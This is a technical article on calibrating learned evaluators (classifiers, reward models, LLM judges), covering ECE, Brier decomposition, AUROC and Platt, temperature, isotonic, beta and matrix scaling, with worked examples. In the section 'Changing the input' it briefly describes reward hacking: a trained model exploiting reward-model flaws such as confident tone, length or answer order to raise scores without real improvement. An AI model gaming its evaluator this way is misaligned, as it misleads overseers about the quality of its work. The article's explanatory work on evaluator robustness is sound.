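# Calibrating learned evaluators: Platt scaling, temperature scaling, and why calibrated confidence does not rule out manipulation

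## Learned evaluators and the meaning of a calibrated score

A learned evaluator is a trained model that gives a score or verdict on something, such as an answer, an image or an essay. When human graders would be too slow or too expensive, researchers and companies use these models to filter content, compare chatbots, decide which answers a person must check, and supply the signal for training other models. The score often looks like a probability, but users can read it as one only if the evaluator is calibrated. Roughly, this means that if the evaluator gives 0.8 to a large batch of answers, about 80 per cent of them are correct.

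A calibrated score can still change when someone rewords an answer, or moves it from second position to first, without making it any better or worse. Users who let people or other models compete for high scores need to know both whether the scores are calibrated and whether such changes affect them.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes raw scores, or logits, and a fixed function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which sends 0 to 0.5 and 2 to about 0.88. With more classes, it is the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the outputs add up to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls the class with the largest output the network's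 prediction and that output its confidence. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents an evaluator of this kind, a trained classifier that outputs the probability that a language model's answer is correct. The sigmoid and softmax put the outputs in the right range for probabilities but do not make them match real frequencies.

A reward model learns from human preferences. People see a prompt and two completions and pick the better one, and engineers train the model to reproduce the picks, usually so that its scores can then train another model. The standard construction, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a language model, attaches a small linear layer to its final hidden state and reads off one number, the reward r. This number has no natural unit. It acquires a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. For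 a prompt x and completions y₁ and y₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the reward of the chosen completion above that of the rejected one. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.8 differ by 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first completion 77 per cent of the time. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.8 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A single reward of 2.0 is therefore not a probability. A reward model of this type is calibrated if people choose the first completion in 77 per cent of the pairs to which the formula gives 0.77, and likewise for other probabilities. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels of "correct" and "incorrect" instead of from comparisons. Their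 output, passed through a sigmoid, estimates the probability that a single answer is correct.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a response or compare two. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these judges, which are not trained for the task, from the scalar reward models just described and from generative reward models, a hybrid that writes out a judgment in prose before giving a preference. Because a judge outputs text, its "score" could refer to more than one thing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that an LLM judge is calibrated is incomplete unless it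 specifies which one.

The three kinds of evaluator developed in partly separate literatures. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, including LLM judges, do much the same job of scoring how good generated content is. Yet in the paper's citation count, fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossed between fields. The definitions below apply to all three.

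### What "calibrated" asserts

Let Y be 1 if the input is a positive (the answer is correct, say) and 0 otherwise. An evaluator is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

The formula conditions only on the score. Of all the inputs that received 0.8, whatever their subject, length or style, 80 per cent must be positives. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this a population-level property: a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time satisfies it perfectly, though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right. For evaluators that pick a verdict and attach a confidence to it, the formula is the same except that Y = 1 means the verdict was right.

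The P in the formula is a probability over some distribution, which in Guo and colleagues' definition is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This is easy to forget because people tend to speak of calibration as a property of the model alone. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.8 to every answer in a set of mathematics answers, of which 90 per cent are correct, and in a set of history answers, of which 70 per cent are correct. On an even mixture of the two, it is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. On history answers alone, it is overconfident by ten percentage points, even though its parameters are the same.

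*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports calibration measurements for Laya, a model that outputs a probability for a decision in one pass instead of generating text. Over all the test items together, Laya's confidence was close to its accuracy. However, its confidence was too low by 0.05 on choices among three to five options and too high by 0.22 on choices among eleven or more. These errors offset each other in the pooled figure, so calibration would be worse for a user whose questions mostly had long lists of options.

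### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can check the definition exactly, because scores vary continuously and a finite sample may contain only one input with a score of, say, 0.8137. The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average stated confidence with its share of correct verdicts. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct verdicts against the average confidence. A calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the plain diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds.

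*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail (2026)* gives the numbers for such a diagram from an LLM judge that compared 490 pairs of answers, A and B. When the probability of A winning, taken from the judge's verdict token, was between 0.8 and 1, it averaged 0.98, but A won 61 per cent of the time. When the judge was asked to state a probability instead, its answers in that range averaged 0.88, and A won 76 per cent of the time. A higher token probability did not always mean that A won more often, since A won 57 per cent of the pairs in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4 but only 36 per cent in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8.

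Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. For each bin, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, weight it by the bin's share of all cases, and add up:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Take an evaluator that has delivered 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
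|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The last column sums to 0.09, so the stated confidence differs from the observed accuracy by nine percentage points on average. This average doesn't show that the evaluator is overconfident at the top and bottom of the confidence range and exactly right in the middle.

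ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) sorts nine predictions into five equal bins and obtains an ECE of about 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.176. The five-bin figure is lower because the wider bins average a wrong prediction at 0.92 confidence with two correct ones at 0.85 and 0.83. The effect shrinks with thousands of cases, but comparing two ECE values means little unless both use the same binning.

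### Why a low ECE proves little

In the example above, 67 of the 100 verdicts were correct. If a rule that states 0.67 every time replaced the evaluator, all 100 cases would fall into one bin with average confidence and accuracy both at 0.67, so the ECE would be 0. The rule ignores the inputs, yet it has a lower ECE than an evaluator that carries real information. Pavlovic gives a similar example with ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0.

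The constant rule lacks discrimination, which ECE does not measure. Discrimination is the capacity of scores to separate positives from negatives, whatever their numerical values. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. The evaluator in the example reaches about 0.70 and the constant rule exactly 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing AUROC.

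The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², and its best value is 0. If an event has true probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest only at p = q, so the forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

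The idea comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting for the score instead of the weather. His remedy was a score that added up the squared errors over all categories. With two categories, rain and no rain, it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the value of today's version. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster with no skill who gave a 0.3 probability of rain each time would have scored 0.42. In 1973 A. H. Murphy split the score into three parts. Machine learning researchers later adopted these tools. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well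 calibrated on two-class tasks, but Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deeper networks of their day were not.

Murphy's split, in the form given by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between the observed frequency at each stated probability and the overall base rate. It is high when different scores go with different outcomes. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it does not depend on the evaluator.

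For the hundred verdicts, reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.013. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.13² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.37², or about 0.036. Uncertainty is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.221. The Brier score is therefore 0.013 − 0.036 + 0.221 = 0.198. The constant rule has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.221. The informative evaluator correctly gets the better, lower score.

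Siegert shows that the first two parts are also differences between Brier scores. Reliability is how much the evaluator's score would improve if we replaced each stated value with the frequency observed at that value (0.9 with 0.8, and 0.5 with 0.3). Resolution is how much better this corrected version would score than the constant rule. Poor reliability is easy to repair. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecast verification, note that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which rescale an evaluator's scores after training, are corrections of this kind.

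The gap between the two qualities can be large in practice. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the answers of a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on 10,705 questions. The model answered 81 per cent correctly. One score came from a linear classifier that reads the model's internal state, another from the same model acting as judge, and a third from the confidence the model stated with its answer.

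| Score | ECE | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Constant at the base rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The constant has the best ECE and the linear classifier the worst. Alves and Vermeersch then asked how many answers a company could accept without human review, using each score, if 95 per cent of the accepted answers had to be correct. It could accept 62.1 per cent using the linear classifier, 0.5 per cent using the judge and none using the stated confidence. The judge gave only 13 distinct scores over the whole set, and its ECE was low because those scores were bunched near the base rate. The Brier score hardly separates the four rows, because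 the linear classifier's poor reliability cancels its good resolution, so reliability and resolution have to be compared separately. A two-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by current standards, and nearly all the questions came from a single reading-comprehension set, so the figures don't indicate how well a stronger judge would do. They do show that a score can have a respectable ECE and still carry almost no usable information.

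Calibration often goes unreported. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Gehrmann observes that reward model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 measure how often the model picks the best response, but not how well its scores are calibrated.

### Changing the input

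All the measures so far take inputs as they come. Three further terms describe what happens when somebody alters one.

A structure-preserving change alters an input without altering what users want the evaluator to judge. For example, when an LLM judge picks the better of two answers, swapping their order in the prompt is structure-preserving because the order doesn't affect how good either answer is. Whether a change qualifies depends on the task. Putting an essay into simpler words qualifies if the evaluator grades historical accuracy, but not if it grades prose style.

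An evaluator is invariant under a set of structure-preserving changes if its output stays the same under each of them, so that f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every change g in the set. When the evaluator compares two answers, f is the probability it assigns to a given answer, regardless of that answer's position. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.7 chance of beating answer B when A comes first. If it still gives A 0.7 when A comes second, it is invariant under the swap for that pair. If A's chance drops to 0.45, the judge is not invariant, and its verdict has changed from A to B. Invariance is relative to the set of changes, just as calibration is relative to a distribution, so an evaluator's output can be unaffected by answer order but still change when bullet points are added.

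Manipulation means changing an input so that its score rises without a matching rise in what the score should measure. Suppose a wrong answer to a medical question scores 0.4, and someone raises the score to 0.7 by putting "It is well established that" in front of it. The answer is still wrong. Manipulation need not be intentional, because a training procedure that reinforces whatever scores well can arrive at the same phrase by trial and error. When this happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking, which Gehrmann, following earlier work, describes as gaming flaws in the reward model to collect reward without learning the intended behaviour. Gehrmann's survey lists mundane features that can be exploited, such as a confident tone, length, style in place of content, and the order of the answers.

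A structure-preserving change that raises the score is always a manipulation, but so is a change that raises the score while making the answer worse. For example, padding an answer with filler may make it slightly worse but raise its score, and a test limited to changes that preserve merit won't detect this.

Testing for calibration requires labels, because it compares scores with outcomes, averaged over many inputs. A tester can check invariance without knowing which answers are correct, by comparing the evaluator's outputs on two versions of the same input. The constant rule also passes the invariance test, since it returns 0.67 for every input, and nobody can manipulate it. But a useful evaluator has to respond to its inputs, and a reliability diagram does not show which features it responds to.

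## How scores are turned into probabilities

Recalibration leaves the evaluator unchanged and adds a second, much smaller model that converts its scores into probabilities. Engineers fit the small model on a calibration set, a batch of examples with known labels. If 70 per cent of the calibration answers with scores near 3.1 were correct, a new answer that scores 3.1 should get a probability of about 0.7.

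The calibration set should not overlap with the evaluator's training data. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier performs better on its training examples than on new ones. A function fitted on the training examples would therefore return probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

### Platt scaling

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that computes a number f for each input and predicts the positive class if f is above zero. The number is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training the SVM as usual and then passing f through a fitted sigmoid:

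P(Y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B)).

A controls the slope of the curve and B shifts it sideways. A is negative when higher scores go with more positives. Many later papers write the same curve as σ(az + b), with a = −A and b = −B.

Platt chose a sigmoid because SVM scores within each class looked roughly exponentially distributed, and Bayes' rule applied to two exponentials gives a sigmoid. This amounts to assuming that the log odds of a positive are a linear function of the score. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, derive the same curve by assuming instead that the scores in the two classes follow bell curves with equal variance. With equally many positives and negatives, the slope a is the distance between the two class means divided by the variance, and the curve passes through 0.5 halfway between the means. If positives average 1, negatives average −1 and the variance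 is 1, then a = 2, and a score of 0.5 becomes σ(1), or about 0.73. If the variance is 4, the classes overlap more, a falls to 0.5, and the same score becomes about 0.56. When neither assumption is close to the truth, the fitted probabilities can be worse than the raw scores.

Platt fitted A and B by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. In practice a program minimises the log loss

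F(A, B) = −Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the fitted probability for example i and tᵢ is its target. The obvious targets are 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Platt used slightly softer ones. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives in the calibration set, they are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1 / (N₋ + 2).

With 30 positives and 10 negatives, t₊ is 31/32 (about 0.969) and t₋ is 1/12 (about 0.083). The negative target is further from 0 than the positive target is from 1, because ten examples are weaker evidence than thirty.

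The softening matters most when the scores separate the classes perfectly. Suppose all 30 positives score +1 and all 10 negatives score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always has a lower loss, so no best slope exists and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. With Platt's targets, the best curve passes through 0.969 at +1 and 0.083 at −1, which gives a ≈ 2.92 and b ≈ 0.52 (A ≈ −2.92 and B ≈ −0.52). A new input with a score of 0 then gets a probability of 0.63, which is above one half because positives outnumber negatives three to one.

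Platt also had to choose which scores to use for the fit. After SVM training, some of the training examples score exactly f = 1 or f = −1, a pattern that new inputs will not follow. One remedy is to retrain without each example in turn and score the omitted example, which takes a lot of computation. Another is to keep 30 per cent of the data out of training and score that. The third is to split the data into three parts, train on two and score the remaining one, and repeat until every part has been scored.

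*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) corrected several faults in the pseudo-code that Platt published for the fit. The pseudo-code used a Levenberg–Marquardt routine, a method designed for least-squares problems that mixes short downhill steps with longer ones based on curvature. After each trial step, the routine multiplied or divided a damping constant by ten, a rule too simple to guarantee that it reaches the minimum. A programming error also made the loss calculation use the last example's target for every example. Finally, the code computed 1 − p by subtraction. For f = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the true value is about 1.6 × 10^(−28), but standard double-precision arithmetic returns 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and Platt's code replaced that logarithm with −200.

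Lin and colleagues proved that F is convex in A and B, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The minimum is also unique unless all the scores are identical. They could therefore use Newton's method with backtracking, which computes a step from the slope and curvature of the loss, then halves it until the loss falls far enough. They also rewrote the loss so that 1 − p never appears. On 110 fitting problems built from one data set, Platt's code, with the target error corrected, averaged 589 overflow errors and a final loss of 158.62. The new code had no overflow errors and averaged a final loss of 157.83. On a second data set, the two did equally well.

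Many evaluators already output a probability p, and engineers can fit the sigmoid either to p or to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, lists these as separate methods and calls the logit version more natural. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 in the logit version leaves every probability unchanged, but no choice of a and b does this when the sigmoid is fitted to p, because that would require a straight line. Kull and colleagues point out that fitting to p can therefore miscalibrate an evaluator that was already calibrated.

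### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has no offset and works for any number of classes. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

qₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

When Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks, they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the two-class version to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test a set of forecasts by fitting 1/T and checking whether it differed from 1. A value below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much, which is now called overconfidence.

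If two classes have logits 4 and 0, the margin is 4 and the top class gets probability σ(4/T). This is 0.982 at T = 1, 0.881 at T = 2, and 0.731 at T = 4. As T grows, the two probabilities approach equality, and as T approaches 0, the top class's probability approaches 1. The top class is the same at every temperature because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and the softmax gives the largest logit the highest probability. Temperature scaling therefore never changes an evaluator's accuracy.

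Engineers choose T by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. The algebra is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. If example i has logits zᵢₖ and true class yᵢ, its loss is

ℓᵢ(β) = log Σₖ e^(βzᵢₖ) − β × (logit of the true class yᵢ).

The derivative of the first term is Σₖ qᵢₖzᵢₖ, the average of the logits weighted by the probabilities at that temperature. This is the expected logit. The derivative of the whole loss is the expected logit minus the true-class logit, and at the minimum its average over the calibration set is zero:

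mean expected logit = mean true-class logit.

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts, each with a logit of 4 for its chosen class and 0 for the other, and 88 are right. The true class has a logit of 4 in 88 cases and 0 in 12, so its mean logit is 3.52. At T = 1, the chosen class gets probability 0.982, so the expected logit is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93, which is too high. Raising T to about 2.0 lowers that probability to 0.88, which makes the expected logit equal the mean of 3.52.

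The same condition can be put in terms of entropy. The entropy of the tempered probabilities, −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, measures how spread out they are. Substituting the formula for qₖ shows that it equals log Σₖ e^(βzₖ) minus β times the expected logit. The loss is the same expression with the true-class logit in place of the expected logit. Subtracting one from the other and averaging gives

mean loss − mean entropy = β × (mean expected logit − mean true-class logit),

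and the right-hand side is zero at the best temperature. The average entropy then equals the average loss. In other words, the loss is on average what it would be if the labels were random draws from the tempered probabilities. Guo and colleagues plotted both quantities for a network in the course of training, and after the fit the two curves coincided.

T can also be set without using the log loss. Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues that chooses T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy. This gives the same temperature as minimizing the log loss when all the margins are equal, as in the example, but not in general.

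The second derivative of the loss with respect to β = 1/T is the variance of the logits under the tempered probabilities, averaged over the calibration set. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in β, and a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum. The loss is generally not convex in T. It levels off at log K for K classes as T grows, whereas a convex curve that has started to rise from its minimum must keep rising at least as fast.

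Temperature scaling can still go wrong if the evaluator classifies every calibration example correctly. The loss then keeps falling as T shrinks, so the fit drives T to 0 and all confidences to 1. This can easily happen by chance. An evaluator that is right 95 per cent of the time will get 20 out of 20 calibration examples right in about 36 per cent of samples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the fit can't make the evaluator more confident than it was, or smoothing the loss slightly. Platt's softened targets address the same problem.

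Temperature scaling also works when an LLM judge's API returns class probabilities but not logits. For a given input, the log probabilities differ from the logits by the same constant in every class, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. If two classes have probabilities 0.982 and 0.018, scaling with T = 2 means taking the square roots (0.991 and 0.134) and dividing each root by the sum of the roots. The first class's probability becomes 0.881, the same as if the logits had been divided by 2.

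Temperature is also a setting for generating text with language models. The formula is the same, but users set this temperature by hand to make the output more or less varied, and the model applies it separately to each token (a word or word fragment). Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature does not always make the text as a whole less predictable. In their two-token example, the second token is nearly certain after one possible first token and close to a coin toss after the other. Lowering the temperature makes the coin-toss case more likely, so over some range a lower temperature makes the pair less predictable.

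Raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a classifier's probabilities for a given input, and Mattei and Loureiro interpret this geometrically. Suppose the probabilities p for one input have no zeros and a single top class. Among all distributions q with a chosen entropy, the one closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), is always a tempered version of p. Temperature scaling therefore projects p onto the set of distributions with that entropy. In one of their examples, p is (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and the target entropy is 0.9. The closest distribution is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), with β ≈ 0.37, or T ≈ 2.7.

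Versions of this theorem date back to at least 1978. Under other measures of closeness, temperature scaling is generally not the solution. The theorem applies to each input separately and takes the desired entropy as given, but in practice a single T is used for every input. Guo and colleagues show that, among all ways of assigning probabilities across the calibration set for which the mean expected logit equals the mean true-class logit, temperature scaling gives the largest total entropy. It therefore adds no confidence beyond what that condition requires. Neither result shows that the tempered probabilities match the observed frequencies.

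### Offsets and position preference in comparisons

The difference between Platt scaling and temperature scaling matters in practice when an LLM judge compares two answers. Let z be the judge's logit for the answer in first position. Suppose the judge favours whichever answer comes first, so that z is the sum of a term for quality and a constant 0.8 for position. If answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, then z is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when A comes first. When B comes first, z is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the judge favours B.

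| Treatment of z | Probability for A when first | Probability for A when second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Platt, a = 1 and b = −0.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Without calibration, the verdict depends on the order in which the two answers are presented. Temperature scaling brings both probabilities closer to 0.5 but moves neither across it, because z/T has the same sign as z. Two equally good answers would have z = 0.8, so the first would win at any finite temperature. The offset in Platt scaling subtracts the 0.8, which makes the verdict the same in both orders.

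Maximum likelihood finds such an offset automatically. With plain targets of 1 and 0, the best b makes the average fitted probability equal the observed share of positives, which here are the pairs won by the first answer. If engineers include every pair in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half of them, so the fitted probabilities for the first position must also average one half. Fitting a temperature does not impose this requirement.

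An offset removes only the average position effect. If the average is 0.8 but the effect for one pair is 2.0, 1.2 remains after the correction. If A is again better by 0.5, A gets 0.85 in first position and 0.33 in second, so the verdict still depends on the order.

A Bradley–Terry reward model that scores each completion separately has no position effect to correct. Swapping the two completions turns r₁ − r₂ into r₂ − r₁, so each completion gets the same probability in either position. An offset would introduce an unwanted preference for one position. A temperature is enough to adjust the scale of the reward differences.

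### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both assume a shape for the curve from score to probability, while isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It assigns the calibration examples the non-decreasing probabilities that have the smallest sum of squared differences from the labels.

An algorithm called pooling adjacent violators finds this assignment. It sorts the examples by score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average. Suppose five examples, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with 0.5. The estimates are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and the algorithm stops because none is higher than the next.

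| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Sometimes one pooling causes another. With the labels 1, 1, 0, pooling the last two gives 1, 0.5, 0.5. The first value is now higher than the second, so all three examples join a single block at 2/3.

In the small example, a single negative at the bottom was enough to produce a probability of exactly 0, and two positives at the top produced a probability of 1. With few examples, isotonic regression can fit noise in the data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it does at least as well as Platt's sigmoid once there are roughly 1,000 examples.

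Pooling also creates ties. Before the fit, the positive at 0.4 ranked below the negative at 0.5, and the AUROC on these five examples was 5/6, or 0.83. After the fit, the two share a value, so the pair counts as half correct and the AUROC rises to 0.92, although the evaluator is no better at telling them apart. When pooling ties examples that were correctly ordered, the AUROC falls. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can disrupt rankings when the calibration set is small, whereas strictly increasing functions preserve them.

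Histogram binning cuts the range of scores into bins and gives each new score the share of positives among the calibration examples in its bin, so the estimated probability can fall as the score rises. Siegert's definition of reliability relies on the same correction. The bins can be equally wide or hold equal numbers of examples. If 200 examples are split equally among ten bins, each bin has 20, and a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.11. Fewer bins give steadier estimates but group together inputs with quite different scores.

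Guo and colleagues describe isotonic regression as a version of binning that chooses the bin boundaries and values together, with the values in ascending order. A third method, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, computes the calibrated probability under many binnings and averages the results, weighting each binning by how well it accounts for the calibration data.

These binning methods work on one probability at a time. With more than two classes, engineers usually calibrate each class separately against all the others and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. This can change which class has the highest probability.

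### Beta, vector and matrix scaling

Beta calibration applies to evaluators that output a probability s between 0 and 1. The bell curves behind Platt's sigmoid extend to infinity in both directions and cannot describe such scores exactly. Kull and colleagues replaced them with beta distributions, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, and obtained

P(Y = 1 | s) = σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c).

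The three parameters allow the curve to have different shapes near 0 and near 1. Ordinary logistic regression can fit them, with log s and −log(1 − s) as inputs. If a = b, the formula is Platt scaling on the logit of s, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every score unchanged. The curve never falls if a and b are both at least 0. An unconstrained fit could make one of them negative, although this never happened in Kull and colleagues' experiments. Their remedy is to set the negative coefficient to 0 and fit again.

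They also give a case where beta calibration is exactly right. A naive Bayes classifier treats its pieces of evidence as independent. If it receives the same calibrated probability of 0.8 three times, it combines them as if they were separate findings and outputs 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985. Beta calibration with a = b = 1/3 and c = 0 brings this back to 0.8. These values make it equivalent to temperature scaling at T = 3, so temperature scaling can exactly undo overconfidence that comes from counting all the evidence three times.

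Vector and matrix scaling are more flexible ways to calibrate multiclass evaluators. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K offsets, and then applies the softmax. Each new logit can depend on all the old ones, so if an image classifier often mistakes wolves for dogs, a high "dog" logit can raise the "wolf" logit. Vector scaling restricts W to a diagonal matrix, so each class has its own multiplier and offset. Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities. With two classes, matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling.

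Vector and matrix scaling have many more parameters than temperature scaling. With 100 classes, vector scaling fits 200 parameters and matrix scaling fits 10,100. With 1,000 classes, matrix scaling needs more than a million, and a calibration set of a few thousand examples cannot determine them without further constraints. For this reason, Guo and colleagues' early results favoured temperature scaling. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) constrains the extra parameters with penalties that reflect the structure of the matrix and reports substantial gains over the older versions, so matrix scaling's poor early results were partly due to how people fitted it.

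### Parameters, data and order

A recalibration method can change which of two inputs scores higher, which matters to someone choosing the best of several answers. It can also change which class scores highest for a single input, and so change the verdict. In the table, K is the number of classes, and a "strict" method never creates a tie or a reversal between inputs.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Calibration data | Order of inputs | Top class |
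|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | little | strict with two classes; can change with more | never changes |
| Platt scaling | 2 | little | strict if a > 0 | can change |
| Beta calibration | 3 | little | strict if a and b are at least 0 and not both 0 | can change |
| Isotonic regression | one per step | about 1,000 or more | weak: ties but no reversals | can change |
| Histogram binning | one per bin | enough for every bin | can change | can change |
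| Vector scaling | 2K | more as K grows | can change | can change |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | far more as K grows | can change | can change |

Preserving the evaluator's ranking of inputs helps only if that ranking is right. Suppose a two-class evaluator has given 100 verdicts with a margin of 2, of which 90 were right, and 100 with a margin of 4, of which 75 were right. Temperature scaling gives T ≈ 2.3, which assigns a confidence of 0.70 to the first group and 0.85 to the second. Confidence is then 20 percentage points too low in the first group and 10 too high in the second, although the condition on the mean logits holds exactly. Isotonic regression on the margins pools the two groups and assigns both 0.825. Histogram binning with one bin for each margin returns 0.90 and 0.75, which matches the data but reverses the evaluator's ranking. Platt scaling on the margins would return the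 same two numbers by using a negative slope. Kull and colleagues rule this out by requiring a slope of at least 0, on the assumption that a higher score should mean a higher probability. Only more calibration data can show whether a reversal reflects a real fault in the evaluator or an accident of sampling.

With two classes, the confidence after temperature scaling is σ(margin/T), so the input with the larger margin has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, the order can change with temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512, but at T = 3 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. The first input's two lower logits are both moderately below the top one, while the second input has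 one just below the top and one far below it. Raising the temperature moves more probability to the lower two classes in the first input than in the second, so the first loses more confidence.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a second example, with three images and four classes. The images rank A, B, C by confidence at T = 1, but B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3. According to the first paper, few inputs are likely to change places in practice, but the examples show that temperature scaling does not always preserve the order of inputs.

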